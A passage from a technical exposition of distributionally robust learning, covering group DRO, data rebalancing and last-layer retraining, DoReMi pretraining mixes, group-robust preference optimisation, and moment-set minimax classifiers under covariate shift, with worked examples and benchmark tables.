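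DPO is a two-label classification problem with a logistic loss, so the theorems of Hu and colleagues are relevant to it. In the ideal limit, KLDPO multiplies the margin that DPO would learn by $\tau/(1+\tau)$, which is one eleventh at $\tau = 0.1$. It still favours whichever response most of the training population preferred, even if the majority later changes. It can keep the model closer to its starting point when the labellers disagree, which may help if the next population holds the opposite view. The experiments use extreme settings, however. At $\tau = 0.005$, a pair gets about 22,000 times the weight of another whose loss is only 0.05 lower. The heavily weighted pairs may be informative or mislabelled. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels and a loss of average usefulness among the limitations of robust DPO.

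Later methods restrict the adversary, much as Hu and colleagues recommended. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that developers control which prompts and responses they collect but remain uncertain about human preferences however much data they gather. Its method, DPO-PRO, therefore keeps the distribution of prompts and responses fixed and puts a chi-square ball around the label probability of each pair. If 70% of labellers prefer a response and the radius is 0.04, the adversary can lower that share to about 61%, and the model learns the smaller margin. At a radius of 0.25 the range includes 50%, so the safest margin is zero and the pair has no influence on the ideal solution.

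Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three kinds of shift that KLDPO and WDPO do not distinguish: in the mix of groups, in the prompts within a group, and in the preferences for a given prompt and pair of responses. The adversary may change the group weights, perturb the numerical representation of a prompt, and flip a share of the labels, each within its own radius. Flipping a share $\rho$ of the labels on a pair with positive margin $m$ raises its expected loss by $\rho m$, so the label flips act as a penalty on overconfident margins. Jian and Yang report results comparable to or better than those of DPO and earlier robust versions under several kinds of shift. Their convergence guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group, so a large data set does not help much if one group supplied only a few comparisons.

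## What if the adversary may only change the mix of known groups?

Hu and colleagues proposed letting only the proportions of whole categories change, within a limit. *Group DRO* keeps the categories and drops the limit. Suppose the training distribution is a mixture of $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$. The adversary may choose any mix of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g = 1\Big\}.$$

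The expected loss under a mix is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. The adversary therefore puts all the weight on the worst group, and the worst-case risk is

$$\max_{g}\, R_g(\theta), \qquad R_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

With day and night as the groups, this is 60% for detector A and 30% for detector B. The formula does not include the groups' shares of the training data, so a group with 56 examples matters as much as one with 3,500.

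Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the method against *spurious correlations*, patterns that help predict the label in most of the training data but have no bearing on the true label. They formed one group for each combination of a label and a suspect attribute, such as "water bird on a land background". Training requires each example's group, but the finished model predicts without it.

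### The algorithm

Measuring every group's loss on all the data before each update would be slow. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group instead, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
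3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, by a step proportional to $q_g$.

With four groups weighted 0.25 each and $\eta_q = 0.1$, an example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight to about 0.29 and lowers the others to about 0.24. These changes compound, so if one group's loss exceeds another's by 1 on average, the first group's weight is $e^5 \approx 148$ times the second's after 50 draws from each. The higher weight makes the gradient steps on that group larger, which brings its loss down, and the weight then moves to whichever group has become the worst.

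For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the parameters over $T$ steps has a worst-group loss within a multiple of $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best possible. The multiple grows slightly faster than the number of groups, which is one reason not to define hundreds of them. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are non-convex. Each pass through the data takes within 5% of the time that ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes.

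### Networks that memorise the small groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. They built Waterbirds by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water, with 95% of the training birds on the matching background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. The task in CelebA is to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with words such as "never" are more likely to be contradictions, and only 1,521 of them are entailments.

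The image models were pretrained ResNet50s and the text model was a pretrained BERT. Each cell shows the average test accuracy in per cent, then the accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 | – |
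| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of every group's *training* examples correctly, which left the adversary almost no loss to reweight. Such a network can judge most birds by their background and memorise the 56 training examples of water birds on land, which does not help it classify new ones.

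A strong penalty on the size of the parameters, or stopping after a single pass through the images, prevents this perfect fit. The model then misclassifies some training images, and ERM and group DRO differ in which ones. With the penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst Waterbirds group, against 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on both image tasks.

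Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement under standard training, but it raised their Waterbirds result from 60.0% to 76.9%. Two networks that both fit all the training data can still differ on new data. Zhai and colleagues prove that reweighting ends at the same model as ERM in the limit, but this experiment evidently did not reach that limit.

Even a penalised model is less accurate on new examples than on training examples, and the gap is widest for small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group, the 56 water birds on land, and 0.03 for the largest. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy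 on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Would simple rebalancing do as well?

An alternative is to fix the weights in advance so that each group counts equally. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always yields the group DRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. In their tuned comparison, group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than equal weighting on Waterbirds (91.4% vs. 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% vs. 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% vs. 64.8%).

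Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, with 50 random hyperparameter settings per method and five runs of each. They added CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments in online forums, where the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. "Subsampling" means discarding examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

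| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal group weights | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and subsampling trained about seven times faster. On Waterbirds, subsampling uses 224 of the 4,795 images. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation of such results for support vector machines on heavy-tailed data. These classifiers place their boundary according to the most extreme examples. A larger group contains more of them, which shifts the boundary into the smaller group's region.

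ERM also did far better here than in the earlier experiments, with 85.5% on Waterbirds against 63.7% in the tuned comparison of Sagawa and colleagues, so some of the original gap seems to have come from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues chose every model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ERM lost 15.6 points and group DRO lost 14.9. These losses were roughly twice the difference between the two methods, so group labels helped more in choosing a model than in training one.

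The other challenge concerns what ERM learns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% on test images with a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied on the background.

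Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the ERM network and refits only the last layer, on a small data set with equally large groups. Its worst-group accuracies, with the figures they list for group DRO in parentheses, were 92.9% (91.4%) on Waterbirds, 88.3% (88.9%) on CelebA, 74.7% (77.7%) on MultiNLI and 70.1% (69.9%) on CivilComments. DFR needs group labels only for the validation data, and refitting the last layer takes minutes. But the networks for these benchmarks had all been pretrained on large general data sets, so they had presumably already learned many of the relevant features.

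Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data DFR can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. A *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO did better than DFR on most data sets but took longer to train. Two other correction methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD, generally brought larger gains than either. On one artificial data set, group DRO raised accuracy on the smallest groups from almost zero to about half, while accuracy on the large groups fell.

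Group DRO is therefore a strong baseline, but it does not clearly outperform the alternatives. It is most worth using where fixed weights fail, as on MultiNLI, though nobody can reliably tell in advance which data sets those are.

### Groups that are unknown or badly drawn

The guarantee covers only mixes of the named groups. If an engineer groups the detector's images by city, and 10% of each city's images are taken at night, detector A errs on 24% of images in every city and detector B on 25.5%. Group DRO then picks A, whose 60% error rate at night does not appear in any city's average.

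Dividing the data too finely does less damage than using groups that fail to isolate the examples on which the model does badly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the attribute "male", instead supplying the correlated attribute "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant ones, such as "eyeglasses", which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% for ERM. The test was lenient because "wearing lipstick" is a good stand-in for "male".

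When nobody has labelled the groups, a common approach is to guess them from a first model's mistakes. *Just Train Twice* trains briefly with ERM, then trains again with extra copies of the examples that the first model got wrong. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1%, hardly better than ERM, while giving equal weight to each *class* averaged 76.2%. Later methods estimate the groups and pass them to a robust learner. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy on five tabular benchmarks of 72.57% with estimated groups and 73.66% with the true groups, compared with 71.79% for group DRO with the true groups. Such comparisons depend on which labels each method uses, so *ProME* (2026) sorts its competitors by whether they use group labels for training, for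 validation, or for fitting part of the model on validation data.

The distribution within a group can change even when the groups are drawn correctly. Group DRO assumes that future water birds on land will resemble the 56 in the training set, but they may belong to different species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species within the minority group and finds that worst-group accuracy drops notably for most existing methods. A second uncertainty set, placed around each group's own distribution, is meant to fix this. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same idea to census data in which the distribution of education levels shifts. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for DRO without groups, 56% for group DRO, and 61%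 with uncertainty inside the groups. The last gain is smaller than the reported spread of 6 points, so nearly all of the improvement comes from using groups.

### Choosing the mix of pretraining text

A language model's pretraining data come from sources such as web pages, books and code, and developers must decide how much of each to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, treated the sources as groups. The plain worst-group loss is a poor guide here, because some text is inherently hard to predict and would attract all the weight however well the model had learned it. They replaced it with the *excess loss*, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a reference model:

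$$\min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_i \alpha_i \left[L_i(\theta) - L_i(\text{ref})\right].$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word) on source $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the source's weight. A source with a loss of 3.0, where the reference model gets 2.9, has an excess loss of 0.1. A source with a loss of 1.5, where the reference model gets 1.0, has an excess loss of 0.5, so it receives more weight.

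DoReMi first trains a small reference model on a default mix of sources, then trains a small proxy model with the group DRO algorithm. It discards the proxy and uses the source weights, averaged over the proxy's training, as the mix for a large model. The minimax problem concerns the proxy, so only experiments can show whether the weights suit the large model.

In the main experiment, the reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters and the final model had 8 billion. The training data came from the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. The baseline was the same large model trained on the Pile's default mix. DoReMi raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points. It reached the baseline's accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and the small models added 8% to the computation.

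Pile-CC, a set of web pages, went from 11% to 61% of the mix and ArXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, yet the model predicted text from every source better than the baseline did. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources both need few examples, and that training on the rest helps the model predict other sources too. When the proxy model had 1 billion parameters, however, most of the added weight went to OpenWebText, a different set of web pages. They take this as a sign that the problem has several local solutions.

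Later tests of DoReMi have been less favourable. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares it with the sampling mix of OLMo, an openly documented language model. The table shows losses (lower is better) at the largest compute budget, $3 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

| Mix | ARC (science questions) | Flores (translation) | MATH | MBPP (programming) | MMLU (exam questions) |
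|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo sampling | 1.40 | 2.55 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| DoReMi, proportional reference | 1.48 | 2.54 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| DoReMi, uniform reference | 1.96 | 6.02 | 2.42 | 3.74 | 1.77 |

DoReMi trailed the OLMo mix on four of the five tests at all six budgets. The last row is more worrying, because it shows that the result depends heavily on the reference model's mix, which the developer has to pick by hand.

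*DataFlex* (2026) reports small gains over a fixed mix. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion tokens, scored 25.62% on MMLU with DoReMi and 25.17% without. Guessing gives 25% on this four-option test, so neither score shows much knowledge. DoReMi also lowered average log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.409 to 3.358, which is better evidence of a gain. *On Language Models for Creoles* (2021) found no significant benefit from DRO over languages, even with smaller models that were less able to memorise the data.

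Another objection, raised in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), is that the weights may settle only after training has consumed much of the corpus, since large models usually see each text only once. Most successors keep the small models and drop the adversary. RegMix, as *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, trains many small models on different mixes and fits a regression that predicts the best one. ODM adjusts the mix during training with a bandit algorithm, which balances trying out sources against using those that have worked well. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) groups documents into clusters and searches for the mix that does best on validation data from chosen tasks. This suits a developer who knows the tasks, but it no longer protects performance on the worst source.

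The developer chooses how to divide the data into sources. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a domain as one part of whatever partition the developer uses, whether by origin, topic or similarity of content. Two developers with the same text and the same minimax objective can therefore arrive at different mixes if they divide the text differently.

### Groups of people with different preferences

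In preference training, the groups can be the people who compare a model's responses. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$. The algorithm is close to that of Sagawa and colleagues. It draws groups in proportion to their size and divides each loss by the group's share of the data, so that rare draws from a small group count for more. (The method's acronym, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method.) On survey data about global opinions, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups and smaller differences between groups than with non-robust training.

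Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers response 1 to a prompt, and 20% from a group that prefers response 2. Ordinary DPO learns a margin of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ in favour of response 1, which gives the majority a loss of 0.22 and the minority a loss of 1.61. The worst-group loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. The robust model therefore favours neither response, which satisfies neither group. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the user's group to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. This requires the system to have, or ask for, each user's group. With the group in the prompt, the robust objective matters where the groups compete for the model's capacity or where one of them supplied little data.

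MaxMin-RLHF, as described in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's reward. But comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit that group's choices equally well but could change which group has the lowest reward, so the method needs a way to put the groups on a common scale. *APPA* (2026) objects that training only on the worst group discards what the others contribute, and proposes giving every group some weight at every step. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between worst-case and average performance.

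The DPO loss has no problem of scale, but it is higher for groups whose members disagree. If members of one group split 60 to 40 on a typical pair, no model can bring that group's loss below 0.67, while the minimum for a group that splits 90 to 10 is 0.33. The adversary will keep its weight on the divided group even when the model has nothing more to learn from it. To correct for this, one could subtract a reference loss for each group, as DoReMi does for sources of text, provided the reference model fits all the groups about equally well.

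## What if the adversary must only match summary statistics of the data?

An adversary that reweights examples or groups leaves every input with its original label. Under a *moment set*, the adversary may assign new labels, as long as certain averages match those in the training data. Herbert Scarf's seller, who knew only the mean and variance of demand, faced a set of this kind. In classification, the designer chooses which *features* to average, where a feature is a numerical function $\phi_j(x, y)$ of an input and its label.

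In the most common version, the adversary keeps the training inputs and picks label probabilities $q(y \mid x)$ for each of them. With $\phi$ for the list of all features, the set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ q : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_y q(y \mid x_i)\,\phi(x_i, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(x_i, y_i) \Big\}.$$

Suppose 36 of 90 day images and 6 of 10 night images contain a pedestrian. If the only feature is 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 otherwise, its average is 0.42, and the adversary may place pedestrians in any 42 images, including all of the night images or none of them. Suppose we add a second feature that is 1 only for night images with a pedestrian. Its average is 0.06, so the adversary must place pedestrians in exactly 6 night images, though it can still choose which 6.

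### Logistic regression as a robust method

Let the learner output probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ and measure it by the log loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is high when the true label had a low probability. The robust problem is

$$\min_p \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_y q(y \mid x_i)\left[-\log p(y \mid x_i)\right].$$

The solution takes four steps.

1. Swap the minimum and the maximum. The loss is convex in $p$ and linear in $q$, and both sets are convex, so the value stays the same.
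2. Solve for the learner. Against a known $q$, the log loss is lowest at $p = q$, where it equals the entropy of $q$, a measure of how uncertain the labels are. The adversary therefore looks for the most uncertain labels that have the right averages.
3. Solve for the adversary. Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\theta_j$ to each average and another, $\nu(x)$, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(y \mid x)$ to zero gives $-\log q(y \mid x) - 1 + \theta \cdot \phi(x, y) + \nu(x) = 0$.
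4. Find the multipliers. Substituting the solution back leaves a function of $\theta$ to minimise, and this function is the average log loss of the model on the training data.

The resulting model is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x, y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x, y'))}.$$

This is ordinary logistic regression when there are two labels and the features equal $x$ for one label and zero for the other. Topsøe published the underlying minimax idea in 1979, and Grünwald and Dawid developed it in 2004 as robust Bayesian decision theory. In *Distributionally Robust Graphical Models*, Fathony, Rezaei and colleagues (2018) use the same argument to derive the conditional random field, a counterpart of logistic regression for several linked labels.

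The derivation shows which changes in the data distribution logistic regression is already robust to. The model's log loss on an example is $\log Z(x) - \theta \cdot \phi(x, y)$, where $Z(x)$ is the denominator above. Every distribution in the set has the same distribution of inputs and the same average of $\phi$, so the model has the same expected log loss under all of them.

Averages from a small sample are noisy, and matching them exactly leads to overfitting. If the designer lets the average of feature $j$ differ from its measured value by up to $\lambda_j$, the training objective gains a penalty $\sum_j \lambda_j |\theta_j|$. This is L1 regularisation with a separate strength for each feature.

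### An adversary that maximises the error rate

More accurate probabilities can lower the log loss without affecting any decision. For example, raising a prediction from 95% to 99% can lower the loss but leaves the predicted label unchanged. Fathony and colleagues argue that this makes learning inefficient when data are limited. Minimising the training error rate directly is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018) shows that replacing the training labels with an adversary restricted to a moment set makes the problem convex, provided the learner may randomise its predictions.

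Write $f_j = \theta \cdot \phi(x, j)$ for the score of label $j$. Lagrange multipliers again absorb the constraints, and the game splits into a separate one for each training example $(x, y)$:

$$\max_q \min_p \; \Big[ \Pr(\text{the learner's label differs from the adversary's}) + \sum_j q_j f_j - f_y \Big].$$

The learner's best reply to $q$ is to guess the most probable label, which is wrong with probability $1 - \max_j q_j$. The adversary therefore has two aims: to spread the probability evenly, so that the label is hard to guess, and to favour labels with high scores. Its problem is a linear program, so some corner of the feasible region is optimal. At a corner, every label either has probability zero or ties for the highest probability. The adversary thus picks a non-empty subset $S$ of the labels and gives each label in it probability $1/|S|$. The learner then errs with probability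 $(|S|-1)/|S|$, and the *adversarial zero-one loss* is

$$\mathrm{AL}(f, y) = \max_{S \neq \emptyset} \; \frac{\sum_{j \in S} (f_j - f_y) + |S| - 1}{|S|}.$$

Suppose a detector gives "pedestrian" a score of 1, "cyclist" 0.5 and "empty road" −1, and the true label is "cyclist". The subset {pedestrian} gives 0.5, {pedestrian, cyclist} gives $(0.5 + 0 + 1)/2 = 0.75$, and all three labels give 0.33. No other subset gives a larger value, so the loss is 0.75. If the true label is "pedestrian", the loss is 0.25. The learner's optimal strategy is to answer "pedestrian" 75% of the time and "cyclist" 25% of the time, so for both labels the loss equals the learner's probability of error. If the true label is "empty road", the loss is 2.25, while the probability of error is 1. Like other convex surrogates, the loss is an upper bound on the error.

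To avoid trying all of the more than one million subsets of 20 labels, the computer sorts the labels by score and adds them one at a time until the loss stops rising. Fathony and colleagues derive similar formulas for other losses, including one that lets the system decline to answer for a fixed penalty of at most half the penalty for a mistake. Under that loss, the system declines whenever the two highest scores are less than 0.5 apart.

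### Why the loss finds the best label

In the earlier example with label probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the Crammer–Singer hinge loss is lowest when all three labels tie. Let $a$ again be the lead of the most likely label's score over the other two. For $a$ between 0 and 1, the adversarial loss is $\frac{2}{3}(1-a)$ if the first label is correct and $\frac{1}{3}(2+a)$ otherwise. Its expectation is

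$$0.4 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}(1-a) + 0.6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}(2+a) = \tfrac{1}{3}(2 - 0.2a).$$

The expected loss falls from 0.67 at $a = 0$ to 0.60 at $a = 1$, then rises as $0.6a$. The minimum is therefore at $a = 1$, where the best label is clearly ahead and the expected loss equals the lowest possible error rate.

The general proof of Fisher consistency follows the same pattern. At the optimal scores, the true label probabilities must be one of the adversary's best choices. If the best label is unique, this forces its score to be exactly 1 higher than every other score. Fathony and colleagues extend the result to any loss that is lower for a correct answer than for a wrong one, but they prove a weaker statement when several labels tie for best.

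Only one of the three main extensions of the hinge loss to many labels, the one by Lee, Lin and Wahba, is Fisher consistent. It uses each label's score on its own instead of comparing it with the correct label's score, and it often performs poorly when there are few features. The adversarial loss compares scores and is also Fisher consistent. Softmax cross-entropy is too, so consistency is no reason to prefer the adversarial loss to logistic regression. The case for the adversarial loss depends on its performance with limited data and features, which Fathony and colleagues report is competitive.

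Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence set ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. Their theorem does not apply here, because this adversary changes the labels rather than reweighting a classifier's existing mistakes. But the minimax problem is again ERM with a different surrogate loss, and with unlimited data and features it again leads to the best classifier for the training distribution.

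### Error bounds from the training data

Farnia and Tse derived the same loss in 2016 and called it the minimax hinge. Their uncertainty set also keeps the training inputs fixed. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) object to this in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*. Future images will not be copies of the training images, so a set of distributions over only the training inputs does not contain the true distribution, and its worst-case risk is not an upper bound on the future error rate.

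*Minimax risk classifiers* let the adversary choose the inputs as well. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, introduced them, and the 2022 paper extends the theory to infinite sets of inputs and speeds up the training. The set contains every distribution $Q$ over inputs and labels with

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_j(X, Y)] - \tau_j\right| \le \lambda_j \quad \text{for every feature } j,$$

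where $\tau_j$ is the average in the training data. The classifier minimises

$$1 - \tau \cdot \theta + \max_{x,\,S} \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \theta \cdot \phi(x, j) - 1}{|S|} + \sum_j \lambda_j |\theta_j|.$$

The third term is a maximum over all possible inputs because the adversary can put its probability wherever the model is weakest. If the inputs were fixed, the term would be an average over the training inputs. In practice, the computer searches for the maximum only among the training inputs, and the resulting error shrinks as their number grows. The minimum value is an upper bound on the classifier's error rate for every distribution in the set, so training produces the bound without extra computation. A second convex problem gives a lower bound.

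How far to trust the bounds depends on the tolerances $\lambda_j$. For features bounded by 1, the simplest formula that covers the true distribution with probability $1 - \delta$ sets every tolerance to

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log(2\,d\,k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of functions of the input and $k$ the number of labels. With 1,000 functions, two labels, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.15. In most of their experiments, Mazuelas and colleagues use 0.3 standard errors instead, which is below 0.01 in this example. A normally distributed average lies within 0.3 standard errors of its true value only 24% of the time. With hundreds of features, the true distribution will almost certainly lie outside the set.

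Mazuelas and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and prove that the bound degrades gradually. The true error rate can exceed it by at most $\sum_j (e_j - \lambda_j)|\theta_j|$, where $e_j$ is the actual error in the average of feature $j$. Small tolerances tend to give better classifiers but only approximate bounds, so large ones are better suited to a guarantee. One can train with small tolerances and then use large ones to compute a valid bound for the same classifier.

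They tested whether the bounds are good enough to choose a model. They used each method to choose the width of its kernel, which controls how smooth the classifier is, on ten data sets from the UCI repository. The error rates below are averages of their listed results for the ten data sets.

| Method | How it chose the width | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Ten-fold cross-validation | 17.1% |
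| Minimax risk classifier, most probable label | Its upper bound | 17.4% |
| Minimax risk classifier, randomised | Its upper bound | 19.7% |
| Logistic regression with a Wasserstein ball | Its upper bound | 20.9% |

The bound needs one training run for each candidate width, whereas cross-validation needs ten runs per width. The gap between the bound and the test error was about 5 percentage points for the randomised classifier and 10 for the deterministic one. A 10-point gap is wide for a classifier with an error rate of 17%, but the bound is still informative. The Wasserstein method used the same radius on all the data sets, so it may perform better with tuning than this comparison shows.

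These guarantees cover only sampling error, because they assume that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution the classifier will face.

### When the inputs come from somewhere else

In 2014, Liu and Ziebart adapted the moment set to covariate shift. The Future of Life Institute funded this line of work a year later. Training inputs come from a *source* distribution, and inputs in use come from a *target* distribution. The adversary's labels must match the feature averages on source inputs, because only those inputs have known labels, but the learner minimizes log loss on target inputs.

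The four steps from logistic regression still work, but the two parts of the Lagrange condition now have different weights. The entropy term has weight $P_{\text{trg}}(x)$ and the feature term has weight $P_{\text{src}}(x)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left( \frac{P_{\text{src}}(x)}{P_{\text{trg}}(x)}\; \theta \cdot \phi(x, y) \right).$$

The model multiplies the scores by the ratio of densities. If "pedestrian" scores 2 higher than "no pedestrian", the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99.8% at a ratio of 3, 88% at a ratio of 1 and 55% at a ratio of 0.1. Where the training data are very sparse compared with the data in use, the ratio is close to 0 and every label gets nearly the same probability.

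Importance weighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, uses the inverse ratio. When each night image gets a weight of 5, as in the earlier example, a few noisy ones can distort the model. The robust method instead shrinks the scores on night images to a fifth of their size. Training compares the feature averages that the model predicts on source inputs with the observed averages, so it needs no target labels.

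Matching only a few features constrains the adversary so little that the model's predictions are uncertain almost everywhere. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) therefore adds a *kernel*, which lets a model use a very large set of features without computing each one. In a two-dimensional example, going from first-order to third-order features lowered the log loss on the target from 0.74 to 0.53.

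They then compared the kernel version with logistic regression and with importance weighting on six tasks. All three methods used a kernel. For Vehicle, Segment and Sat, they created a shift by sampling source and target examples from different regions of the data. For Abalone, the source was infant shellfish and the target was adults. For two pairs of MNIST digits, they added noise to the test images. Each cell in the table shows the target log loss in bits (lower is better), then the accuracy. The second column shows the log loss of a model that gives every label the same probability.

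| Task | Equal probabilities | Robust | Logistic regression | Importance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 / 38% | 16.41 / 37% | 87.69 / 33% |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 / 71% | 9.62 / 70% | 83.75 / 37% |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 / 33% | 205.27 / 30% | 111.57 / 28% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 / 46% | 8.52 / 43% | 6.91 / 42% |
| MNIST, 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 / 87% | 0.44 / 85% | 0.49 / 86% |
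| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 / 88% | 0.46 / 86% | 0.41 / 86% |

On the first four tasks, the robust model's log loss is far lower than that of both competitors, but assigning equal probabilities to all labels would also have beaten them. On Abalone, the robust model did no better than equal probabilities. The method avoids confident mistakes, which matters if a system hands uncertain cases to a person. It is only 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than kernel logistic regression. The formula helps explain this small gain. For fixed $\theta$, the density ratio multiplies all the scores of an input by the same positive number, so it cannot change which label scores highest. The predicted labels change only because training arrives at a different $\theta$.

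### Estimating the density ratio

The formula requires the density ratio at every input. Nobody knows this ratio exactly, so Liu and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equally many of each, an input with a 9% chance of coming from the source has a ratio of about 0.1. Training the classifier requires unlabelled inputs from the target, so this method does not help a designer who has no idea where the system will run. An error in the ratio directly affects the model's confidence. If the true ratio is 0.1 and the estimate is 1, the confidence is 88% when it should be 55%.

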